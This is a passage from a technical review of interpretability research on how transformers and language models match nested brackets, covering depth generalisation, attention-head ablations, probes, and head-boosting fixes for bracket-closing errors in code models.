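Wang and Murfet generated many new strings of each type and built two training sets. For the first, they replaced 36,600 of the 100,000 invalid strings with two copies each of 18,300 almost nested strings. For the second, they removed 67,100 invalid strings and added four copies each of 19,000 almost equal strings. They then trained 100 new networks on each set and on the original data.

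| Training set | Mean accuracy on the test strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| More almost nested strings | 0.4% |
| More almost equal strings | 49.7% |

All 100 networks in the second row learned to count, although one might expect strings only two brackets short of being valid to teach a network to check nesting more carefully.

Almost nested and almost equal strings both have counts that differ by two, so they are about equally hard for a network that compares totals. For a network that looks for violations, almost nested strings offer less evidence, because they have violations only at their last two positions, while almost equal strings have many. This would explain why almost nested strings make the nesting rule harder to implement and almost equal strings make it easier.

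The measurements of λ agree with that reading. On the almost nested data, λ rose substantially for nested networks and hardly changed for equal-count networks, as predicted. On the almost equal data, Wang and Murfet had expected λ to rise for equal-count networks, but it fell for all networks, and most for the nested ones. The networks still shifted towards nesting, as intended, but not in the way the calculation had predicted. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data were too large for a method that assumes tiny ones. In random data, about 500 strings in 100,000 are almost nested and about 3,700 are almost equal. The new sets contained these types about 70 and 20 times as often.

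The 49.7% is an average over networks with widely varying accuracies, so it doesn't mean that half of them learned to nest. The experiment also lacks a comparison set with other strings repeated just as often, which would show how much of the effect came from the choice of strings. The method needed examples of both kinds of network to start with, and Wang and Murfet picked these by their accuracy on the test strings, although they added no such strings to the training data.

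Measuring also takes a lot of computation. For one bracket network, it meant running 20,000 sampled weight settings on all 1,024 strings, or about 20 million single-string passes, while training the network took one million examples.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied the method to a practical problem with a similar structure. A reward model scores a language model's answers and is trained on pairs in which people preferred one answer to the other. Longer and more heavily formatted answers win more often than not, so a model can do fairly well by rewarding style. The researchers reweighted the training pairs of a reward model based on Google's Gemma 2 9B. On test pairs where the worse answer had the more elaborate style, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%. Where the better answer had the more elaborate style, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. It barely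 changed where the styles matched, so the retrained model relied less on style but was no better at judging content.

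## Heads tied to the depths seen in training

Li and colleagues could tell counting from nesting because the two give different answers on some strings no deeper than those seen in training. Memorised depths are harder to detect because a head that stores a separate method for each trained depth differs from a general depth-matching rule only on deeper strings. The general rule can fail on those strings too, if its depth codes become too similar or run out.

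### What a depth-specific head would do

A depth-specific head finds the right opener at some of the trained depths but does nothing useful at new ones. Removing it hurts matching only for closers at the depths it handles. A rule-following head makes the same comparison at every depth, as in Yao and colleagues' hand-built network, so removing it hurts matching at all depths. Its accuracy should fall smoothly beyond the trained depths as long as the depth codes continue in order.

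| Test | Depth-specific head | Rule-following head |
|---|---|---|
| Score the first few unseen depths one by one | Chance level at once, except for closers directly after their openers | Close to the accuracy at trained depths, then a decline |
| Remove the head | Errors at its own depths | Errors at all depths |
| Leave closers at one depth out of the training loss | Errors at that depth | Little change |

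The exception in the first row matters because it could let a network trained to depth 10 solve strings of depth 11 with no code for depth 11. At a string's greatest depth, every closer comes directly after its own opener, because anything between them would nest deeper. A network that copies the type of the previous opener is therefore right at that depth, even if the depth never occurred in training. Depth 12 is the first real test of unseen depths, because those strings contain closers at depth 11 with a complete pair between them and their openers.

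Removing a head is informative only if the experimenter scores each depth separately. By a random-walk calculation, the coin-flip generator spreads closing brackets about evenly over depths 1 to D. In Dyck-(20, 10), where D is 10, losing a head that served a single depth would therefore lower average accuracy by at most about 10 points, and slight damage at every depth could produce the same drop.

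The removal test also needs several heads in the same layer. Friedman and colleagues used one head per layer, as did Sharma and colleagues, so removing the second layer's only head should harm performance at every depth, whatever that head had learned. In such networks, any memorised depths would have to be stored in the head's query and key vectors, and the equivalent test is to remove single directions from those vectors and measure performance at each depth.

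### Heads that point at the stack top

Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, used four heads per layer, which makes their networks better candidates for depth-specific heads. They trained two-layer transformers of width 256 on 32,000 strings of 2 to 50 symbols, with one to four bracket types and no depth bound. The input vectors had no position information. At each position the network had to predict every symbol that could legally come next, and a string counted as correct only if its predictions at every position were right.

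A start token greatly improved accuracy. With two bracket types, networks that had one got 93.3% of strings of 76 to 100 symbols right and 58.8% of strings of 102 to 126. Networks without one got 14.5% and almost zero. The researchers traced this to the vectors that enter the second layer. In `((()))`, the three openers had identical vectors there without a start token and different vectors with one. A depth-matching head can't choose among identical openers, which agrees with the proof that a run of openers is ambiguous without a start token or positional encoding.

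With the start token, second-layer attention was almost hard, with nearly all of each symbol's weight on one position, either the last unmatched opener or, when the stack was empty, the start token. Ebrahimi and colleagues called an attention map compatible with a stack if, at each closer that left the stack non-empty, at least one head gave its highest weight to the new stack top. Networks with a start token were perfectly compatible at the training lengths and mostly compatible on longer strings. Between lengths 50 and 100, compatibility and accuracy correlated at about 0.9 or more. For two bracket types, networks without a start token were almost never compatible, even at lengths 40 to 50, where they were nearly always right, so they used some other method that didn't carry over to longer strings.

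Accuracy also fell with depth. With the start token, it was about 94% at depth 10 and about 72% at depth 20. Without the token, it was about 38% at depth 10 and zero beyond depth 20. The researchers plotted compatibility against length, not depth, so the loss of the stack-like pattern at greater depth is an inference from the lower accuracy. The head may have pointed at the wrong opener or spread its weight too widely.

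These figures are weak evidence about unseen depths. A string of 50 symbols can nest 25 deep, so depth 20 may have occurred in training, though rarely, because reaching that depth and closing every bracket takes at least 40 symbols. The comparison also doesn't rule out length as a cause. All the test strings were longer than any training string, and the networks with a start token made most of their errors after position 80.

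The compatibility measure can't detect depth-specific heads either, because it requires only that at least one head be correct at each closer, and that head can differ from one closer to the next. A network with one head for depths 1 to 5 and another for depths 6 to 10 would be perfectly compatible. In the example string `([([])])`, a single head followed the stack through all four levels, which is evidence against such a division at shallow depths. Ebrahimi and colleagues didn't remove heads one at a time, so nothing similar is known for deeper strings.

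### A formula for every depth that training misses

*Depth Extrapolation of Decoders Trained on Nested Structures* (Richard, 2024) starts from the theory of memorisation, using a single attention head whose input adds a trainable position vector to each symbol's vector. It derives relations that the two kinds of vector must satisfy for the head to reproduce its training sequences. These relations explain why the vectors need more dimensions as the context gets longer and as the training set covers more topics.

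The paper then applies the theory to a small bracket problem, in which a decoder must complete a bounded stack of parentheses. This gives a formula for a transformer that stores only one number per symbol. The transformer fits a training set of a single sequence perfectly, and Richard proved that it also completes any new prefix of parentheses, however deep. A transformer can therefore memorise a tiny training set and still follow a rule that covers all depths.

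Transformers trained on the task by gradient descent did not find this solution. They needed large samples and high-dimensional vectors to approach perfect accuracy even on test sets about as deep as the training set, and they failed as the gap between training and test depths grew. Richard saw a similar result with a decoder that had to simplify Boolean logic formulas. It seemed to do well when it overfitted but failed on more deeply nested formulas.

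Training missed a rule that exists, but the failure doesn't show what the networks learned instead. They may have stored a response for each depth, or learned a rule whose depth signal was reliable only near the depths seen in training. Networks with trainable position vectors may also fail because deeper stacks can reach untrained positions, since completing a stack of depth d takes at least 2d symbols.

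*Nested Depth Generalization in Transformers*, a later study of propositional logic, reports that large models trained from scratch on many expressions of bounded depth showed mild signs of extrapolating to greater depths. However, they did not learn the compact solutions that would have solved the problem perfectly. This partial success fits a rule with a limited range better than a table with one entry per depth.

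### Which signals the network uses

A network might contain a general depth signal without using it to match brackets. Sharma and colleagues tested this in their Dyck-(20, 10) networks. At widths of 16, 32 and 64, the networks were right on 98.2% to 100% of closers at least 10 positions after their openers. The researchers fitted probes for three quantities: depth, the distance between two brackets in the nesting tree, and the type of bracket on top of the stack. They then tried to remove each one.

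| Quantity | How well a probe reads it | Probe fitted on strings of depth 4 or less, tested on strings that reach depth 8 or more | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Correlation 0.67 | Correlation 0.38 | Close to none |
| Tree distance | Correlation 0.35 | Correlation 0.19 | Close to none for up to 8 directions |
| Stack top | 100% accuracy | 100% accuracy | Accuracy falls by about 97 points if the head can't attend to it |

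The last figure comes from the harder languages, which have up to 40 bracket types and depth bounds of up to 18. Removing the stack top's direction from the internal vectors did much less damage than blocking attention to its position. The researchers also changed an opener's type in some strings, then restored the correct internal values at one stage at a time. This repaired all of the wrong closers when done after the second layer's attention and none when done before it. These networks therefore used the same single head for the lookup at every depth in the language.

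The near-zero effect of removing depth is less conclusive. The probes read the output of the last layer, after the second layer's head has already chosen an opener, so removing depth there would change little even if the head had used it. Removing the probe's directions earlier, from the head's queries and keys, reduced the share of attention on the stack top by 0.78 with 8 directions removed and by 0.89 with 32. Removing them from only the queries or only the keys also reduced it strongly, as expected if the head compares the two. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the attention mechanism probably uses these directions even though the later vectors no longer depend on them.

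A second reason for caution is that removing a probe's direction may not remove the information the probe reads. Jiang (2026) tested this in *Refit the Probe* on four-layer transformers trained to output the current depth of a bracket string. Removing the probe's direction from the first layer lowered their accuracy by close to a third, yet a new probe fitted to the altered vectors still read depth perfectly. The networks store depth in several directions, so the effect of removing one doesn't show whether they rely on depth. When Jiang removed 32 directions, found by fitting and removing one probe after another, the networks lost 83% of their accuracy above chance, against 4% for 32 random directions. Because these networks were trained to output depth, we can infer little from this result about how much a network that predicts closing brackets relies on it, but the flaw in the single-direction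 method applies to both.

The probes also give little evidence about whether the depth code continues past the levels the transformers saw in training, because the deeper strings in the table were new only to the probes. The correlation of 0.38 shows that some order carries over from shallow to deep strings. But a string that reaches depth 8 also has many positions at depths 1 to 4, and these could account for much of the correlation. In absolute terms the probe did badly, typically missing the depth by about four levels.

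Some networks may store the stack in a form tied to particular depths. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, fitted a code in Pythia-1B, a public language model, that adds up one term for each slot of the stack. Each term represents whether the slot is occupied and by which bracket type. Removing this 24-dimensional code from the parts of the model that write it lowered closing-bracket accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random subspaces of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. The model therefore uses information that the code captures. But the researchers removed all the slots together, so the experiment doesn't show whether removing the term for slot 5 would harm only closers at depth 5. They also chose the slot-by-slot form themselves, and a general depth code could overlap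 with it.

### How far networks reach past the training depth

*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment that varied depth while holding length fixed, which none of the studies above did. The strings represented nested plans, in which an opener starts a subgoal of one of eight types and a closer ends it. Every string had 48 pairs and 194 tokens. The network had to give the type at each closer, and a string counted as solved only if all 48 answers were right.

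The researchers trained 120 networks with 2 to 12 layers, two widths, and either learned position vectors or rotary encoding. The training strings had depths spread evenly from 1 to a bound of 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then found the greatest depth at which each network solved at least half of 200 new strings. The table covers the 114 networks whose settings reliably led to mastery of the training depths.

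| Training depth bound | Greatest depth solved | Levels past the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 4–5 | 0–1 |
| 6 | 6–9 | 0–3 |
| 8 | 9–12 | 1–4 |

The limit followed the training depth and did not vary systematically with the number of layers, the width or the positional encoding. The paper's theory had suggested that the limit would grow with the number of layers, as it would if each layer cancelled one level of nesting. Networks with twelve layers did no better than networks with two, so their layers probably don't cancel nesting one level at a time.

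A lookup with one entry per depth, together with the copying shortcut, would reach at most one level past the training bound. That explains the table's results for the networks trained to depth 4, but not for the networks that reached depth 12 after training to depth 8. In a string of depth 10, at least one closer at depth 9 has a complete pair between it and its opener. A network with nothing stored for depth 9 would have a one-in-eight chance of guessing that closer's type, so it would solve far fewer than half of the strings. The networks that reached further must have had either a depth code that continued past the bound or a way to match small inner blocks regardless of their absolute depth.

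Networks trained to depth 2 failed at depth 3, although copying would have been enough to handle the new level. A plain lookup with a copying shortcut would have succeeded, so the unfamiliar level must have disrupted either the copying or the matching at depths 1 and 2.

Beyond their limits, the networks solved at most 4% of strings on average. The strict scoring exaggerates the drop, because one wrong closer fails the whole string. If errors were independent, solving half of the strings would take 98.6% accuracy per closer, and solving 4% would take 93.5%. A decline of about five points per closer is compatible with a rule that degrades smoothly, so the drop doesn't show that a lookup suddenly failed.

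Splitting each deep string into strings within the depth the network could handle raised the average success rate past that limit to at least 98.7%. The networks could therefore apply what they had learned to every part of a deep structure, as long as no part was too deep. A lookup and a limited rule would both allow this, so the result doesn't help to choose between them.

### How strong the evidence is

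The evidence that bracket-matching transformers memorise particular depths is weak. No study in this section ran the most direct test, which is to remove individual heads and measure the damage separately at each depth. The closest report of depth-tied behaviour concerns a different task, tree traversal, which lists the items stored in a branching structure. In *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?*, Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to carry out a few steps of a traversal. For two steps, the network could copy the root item from the start of a bracketed section. For three steps, it attended to sections it had already finished, a pattern the researchers did not see in the shallower cases. They describe these as depth-specific tricks. But they inferred this from attention maps at trained depths, and the shallow problems have an easier solution,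 so a network could use a different method for them without having memorised anything.

Several of the failures fit both explanations. A lookup would produce a limit that follows the training depth, but so would a general rule if training fixes its constants only over the depths that occur. A sudden failure doesn't distinguish the two either. The transformer in *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction*, which failed at the first unseen depth, might have stored two cases or learned a rule that depends only on whether any bracket is open. Even the counting network, which follows one rule at every depth, fails abruptly once its codes merge.

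A lookup, like a rule, can produce a gradual decline at trained depths, because deeper levels occur less often in training and the entries for them would be less accurate. This could explain the fall from 94% to 72% in Ebrahimi and colleagues' networks, since depth 20 may have been among the training depths.

The evidence against a pure lookup comes from levels two or more past the training bound. The networks trained on plans of depth 8 solved some strings of depth 10 to 12. Friedman and colleagues' networks averaged about 75% on their deeper test set and still succeeded at depths 11 and 12. Their codes for new depths continued roughly in order, though closer together. Both results suggest that the networks learned a rule with a limited range, at least when training includes more than a few levels.

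Leaving a middle depth out of the training loss would test whether a network memorises a response for each depth or learns an ordered depth code, without needing any deeper strings. Suppose a network trains on Dyck-(20, 10), but the loss skips closing brackets at depth 6. The training strings would still pass through depth 6, so length, position and the depth signal would all stay familiar. A network that had memorised a response for each depth would do badly at depth 6 and well at depths 5 and 7, while one with an ordered depth code would do well at all three.

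## Language models that close brackets in code

Nearly all the networks described so far learned from generated bracket strings, so the researchers knew which depths and lengths occurred in training. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and researchers don't control its nesting. The surrounding code often indicates the type of the next closing bracket. A token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes, can hold several brackets, so the model may have to choose how many to close at once. The larger models also have dozens of layers, with thousands of heads and neurons that all affect the same prediction.

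### Java nested deeper than in training

Friedman and colleagues trained three networks, each with four layers and four attention heads per layer, to predict the next character of Java functions. The 202,395 training functions had at most 512 characters and nested no more than three deep, counting round, square and curly brackets together. That is shallow for Java, where an array index inside a call inside an `if` block is at depth 4, counting the braces of the function body. One test set held 2,817 Java functions nested more than three deep, and others held JavaScript, PHP and Go functions at depths seen in training.

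The researchers simplified the heads as they had for Dyck strings and measured how often each copy agreed with the original network on characters the original got right. Unlike the Dyck copies, these agreed with the original about as often on deeper functions as on familiar ones, but less often on the other programming languages.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that bracket types in human-written code correlate with other features of the context. For example, the next closing bracket is usually curly after a semicolon and a line break, while it is square inside an array index. A network that uses such cues can often predict the closing bracket without identifying the most recent unclosed opening bracket.

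The results for closing brackets alone support this explanation. For these characters, the copies agreed somewhat less with the original on deeper functions, and the gap widened when the researchers assigned bracket types at random and added more types. Random types remove the cues, which makes the code more like a Dyck string. The gap did not show in the overall average because closing brackets are a small share of all characters.

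The experiment measures agreement between two networks rather than accuracy, so it doesn't show how well the original networks close deep brackets. The deeper functions are also longer, averaging 356 characters against 240 for the shallower ones, so this test, too, can't separate the effect of depth from that of length.

### Choosing how many brackets to close

Even when the context reveals the bracket type, a model still has to determine how many brackets are open. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) tested this in seven public language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each prompt was a comment such as `#print the string 454` followed by an unfinished line of Python such as `print(str(str(454`, for which the correct next token is `)))`. All seven models have a single token for each run of one to four closing brackets, so the prompts had one to four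 open brackets. Prompts with the same number of open brackets differed only in their three-digit number.

| Model (year of release) | One closer | Two closers | Three closers | Four closers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (2019) | 100% | 100% | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium (2019) | 100% | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large (2019) | 100% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
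| Pythia-6.9b (2023) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Llama2-7b (2023) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7b (2023) | 99% | 100% | 98% | 87% |

Accuracy falls with depth, but these failures differ from those on Dyck strings. The prompts are only about twenty tokens long, so dilution and unfamiliar positions are unlikely causes. Four open brackets are common in code, so the 2023 models had almost certainly seen that depth in training. The task is hard because a model must know the exact depth to predict the token `))))`, while a network that writes one closing round bracket at a time only needs to know whether any bracket is still open.

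The scores of 0% and 100% partly reflect how similar the prompts are, because a model that slightly prefers the wrong token on one prompt will probably prefer it on nearly all of them. This may be why GPT-2 XL got none of the three-closer prompts right when smaller GPT-2 models got 49% to 93%. The scoring also counts `))` written twice as wrong even when the code is valid, although Rai and colleagues report that models which split a run this way hardly ever finish it correctly.

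In *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (2025), Miller, Rai and Yao tested CodeLlama-7b (2023) on 168 prompts with 2 to 12 opening brackets, some of them already closed. The model was right on all 56 prompts that needed two closing brackets, 76.2% of the 84 that needed three, and all 28 that needed four. All the errors on the prompts that needed three came when the line had nine to eleven opening brackets, while the prompts that needed four had at most eight. The errors were therefore linked to the total number of opening brackets rather than the number still open. A string's earlier depth had a similar effect on some of the LSTMs that Yu and colleagues tested, though in the CodeLlama prompts more opening brackets also meant a longer prompt.

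### Scoring heads and neurons

Rai and colleagues then looked for the parts of each model that produced the right and wrong answers. Residual connections add the output of every head and neuron into one vector at the last position. Ignoring the final normalization, the model's score for a token t is

score(t) = Σ h_c · u_t,

where h_c is the output of component c, u_t is the model's fixed output vector for the token, and the sum runs over all components. Each term is one component's vote for that token. The researchers counted a component as right on a prompt if, among the four closing tokens, it gave its highest vote to the correct one.

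A component's mechanism counted as sound if it was right on at least 70% of prompts in two or more of the four groups. Requiring two groups matters because a head that always promotes `))` is right on every two-closer prompt without counting anything. Miller and colleagues found such a head in layer 27 of CodeLlama. It attended to the innermost open call, as a bracket-matching head should, but it promoted two closers regardless of how many were needed.

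| Model | Heads right in one group | Two groups | Three groups | Four groups | Neurons right in one group | Two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 155 | 0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 38 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 626 | 3 |
| Llama2-7b | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 391 | 5 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 27 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 852 | 6 |

Only head 0 in layer 30 of CodeLlama passed in all four groups. It was right almost 100% of the time, while the full model averaged 96%. Like the second-layer heads in many Dyck networks, it attended mainly to the stack top. The stack top alone doesn't determine how many brackets are open, so the vector the head copies from there probably also contains the depth.

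In Llama2-7b, the same head passed only for two and three closers. CodeLlama is Llama 2 with further training on code, so that training may have extended the range of an existing head. On four closers, the full CodeLlama model scored 87% and the full Llama2-7b model scored 1%.

No neuron passed in more than two groups, because a neuron's output is a fixed vector multiplied by a number that depends on the input. Changing the number's size doesn't change how the neuron ranks the four tokens, and changing its sign reverses the ranking, so at most two of the tokens can ever rank first. For one CodeLlama neuron, the number was negative on prompts that needed one closing bracket and positive on prompts that needed four. But when positive, it raised the scores of both `)))` and `))))`, so it favored a wrong answer as well as the right one.

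Rai and colleagues call this noisy promotion, and they found with a second measure that it was widespread. They counted a component as promoting a token if it raised that token's score at least half as much as it raised any other token's. Some components nearly always promoted the correct closer when it was due, but none promoted a closer only when it was correct. The model's answer therefore comes from adding up many unselective contributions.

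Suppose a reliable head scores the correct token, `))))`, 2 points above `)))`, while ten unreliable heads each score `)))` 0.3 points above `))))`. Together, the heads score the wrong token 1 point higher, even though the reliable head favors the correct one.

### Strengthening the reliable heads

In this example, multiplying the reliable head's output by 1.6 raises its lead to 3.2 points and corrects the answer. RASTEER, the remedy Rai and colleagues propose, works this way. It ranks components by how many groups they pass in, then by a score that combines how often they promote the right closer and how rarely they promote a wrong one. It then multiplies the outputs of the top-ranked components by a factor between 1.1 and 2.0. It boosts the same components at every position and for every number of closers, because in real use the number needed isn't known in advance.

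Boosting the top ten heads raised GPT-2 XL (2019) from 0% to about 100% accuracy on both three and four closers. With sixty heads boosted, every model reached about 100% in all groups except GPT-2 Small on four closers. GPT-2 Small has only one head that is accurate on four closers, but GPT-2 Medium also has only one and still improved. The researchers found no explanation for the difference. Boosting neurons helped little, especially in the smaller models.

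To check for side effects, the researchers boosted twenty heads in the three 2023 models and ran HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. CodeLlama fell from 30.48% to 29.87%, a loss of one problem. Llama2-7b rose from 11.58% to 17.07%, and Pythia-6.9b from 10.36% to 10.97%. Boosting up to sixty heads lowered the scores of CodeLlama and Pythia by 1 to 1.5 points.

In GPT-2 Medium (2019), boosting ten well-chosen attention heads raised accuracy on four closing brackets to about 100%. Also boosting five heads that affect the answer only through later layers cut accuracy to 4%. These five heads had a measurable causal effect on the task, so a head can be necessary at its normal strength but harmful when boosted.

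The gains show that the right count was available inside the models. They are weaker evidence that unreliable components caused the errors, because the same boost would also help if a general preference for shorter runs of brackets were outweighing a correct but weak signal. Silencing the unreliable heads would distinguish these explanations. Miller and colleagues proposed suppressing the layer-27 head but had not yet tried it. The test prompts also followed the same template as the prompts used to rank the heads, and Rai and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may have exaggerated the benefit.

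The models also contain redundant mechanisms. In Pythia-6.9b, either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads raised accuracy on four closers to about 100%. Removing one set might therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, even if the model normally uses it.

### Dilution in a model trained on Python

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, traced how a transformer counts open brackets, which scoring the final votes doesn't reveal. They trained the model on Python code with most of its weights fixed at zero, which leaves few connections to follow. The model had to close a flat list with `]` or a nested list with `]]`.

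The circuit has three steps:

1. The vector for the token `[` marks it as an opener.
2. A head in layer 2 attends almost evenly to all earlier tokens and averages this mark. The size of the average represents the depth of the list.
3. A head in layer 4 uses the average as its query. Unless the average is large enough, nearly all of the head's attention goes to an attention sink, a token that absorbs unneeded weight. When it is large enough, the head promotes `]]`.

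Step 2 resembles the averaged depth signal, except that only opening brackets contribute to it. Longer text dilutes it in the same way, so a nested list after 40 tokens gives the same average as a flat list after 20.

Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict two kinds of error, and both occurred. An unmatched `[` in a comment before a flat list made the model answer `]]`. Making a nested list very long made it answer `]`, and these errors tracked the shrinking average. The second result is the clearest evidence of dilution in a model trained on real text, because the researchers identified the signal and predicted how it would fail before observing the failure in the full model. Ordinary dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists and may use a similar average, but the researchers did not trace their bracket circuits.

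### Nested brackets in a model of ordinary text

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, found bracket heads in a two-layer transformer with eight heads per layer and no feed-forward layers. It was trained on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. To find out what each head does, they replaced its output with its average and collected the 1,000 predictions that worsened most. For one second-layer head, 98% of these predictions closed an earlier bracket, quotation mark or similar symbol. The head usually attended to the matching opener.

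They then tested the head on artificial sentences with parentheses. Replacing its output with its average raised the loss sharply, whether or not the parentheses were nested. Next, they left the head in place and replaced the contributions it received from a group of first-layer heads with their averages. At the end of training, this raised the loss on nested parentheses but had little effect on unnested ones.

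The difference makes sense because a head can close a single pair by a fixed association between `(` and `)`. With nested pairs, it also needs information about which openers are already closed, which the first layer can supply. Wang and colleagues did not determine whether the first-layer heads compute depth. The cooperation also developed late. One of these heads mostly predicted common word fragments at step 8,500 and took on bracket closing by step 50,000.

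### How accuracy falls with depth

*Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (He, 2026) measures accuracy separately by depth and length for small GPT-2-style transformers trained from scratch. The models evaluated logical formulas written without brackets, with each operator after its inputs, and were trained on formulas with at most five operators. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on this task. On new formulas with ten operators, the models' accuracy was 80% at depth 4, 62% at depth 5, 54% at depth 6 and 51% at depth 7.

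He attributes the drop to the number of layers, assuming that each layer can resolve only one level of nesting. But networks with four and eight layers differed by at most one percentage point at every depth up to 10, so a shortage of layers is probably not the main cause. Zhang and colleagues found the same result with nested plans.

The evidence about depth is less systematic for larger models. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) found that small transformers trained on nested parentheses handled shallow strings but not deep ones, and that putting completed brackets before the strings made little difference. It reports similar behaviour in leading models of the time, but only anecdotally. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) lists deep nesting among the main causes of errors in large models, including errors on strings of n a's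 followed by n b's when n is large.

*LatentMD* (2026) examined a related task, closing Markdown code blocks, in text written by nine language models. A line of three or more backticks, called a fence, opens or closes a block. When the models left an outer block open, they had nearly always closed at least one inner block correctly. Even in the worst model, fewer than 0.2% of responses had no fence after the one that opened the outer block.
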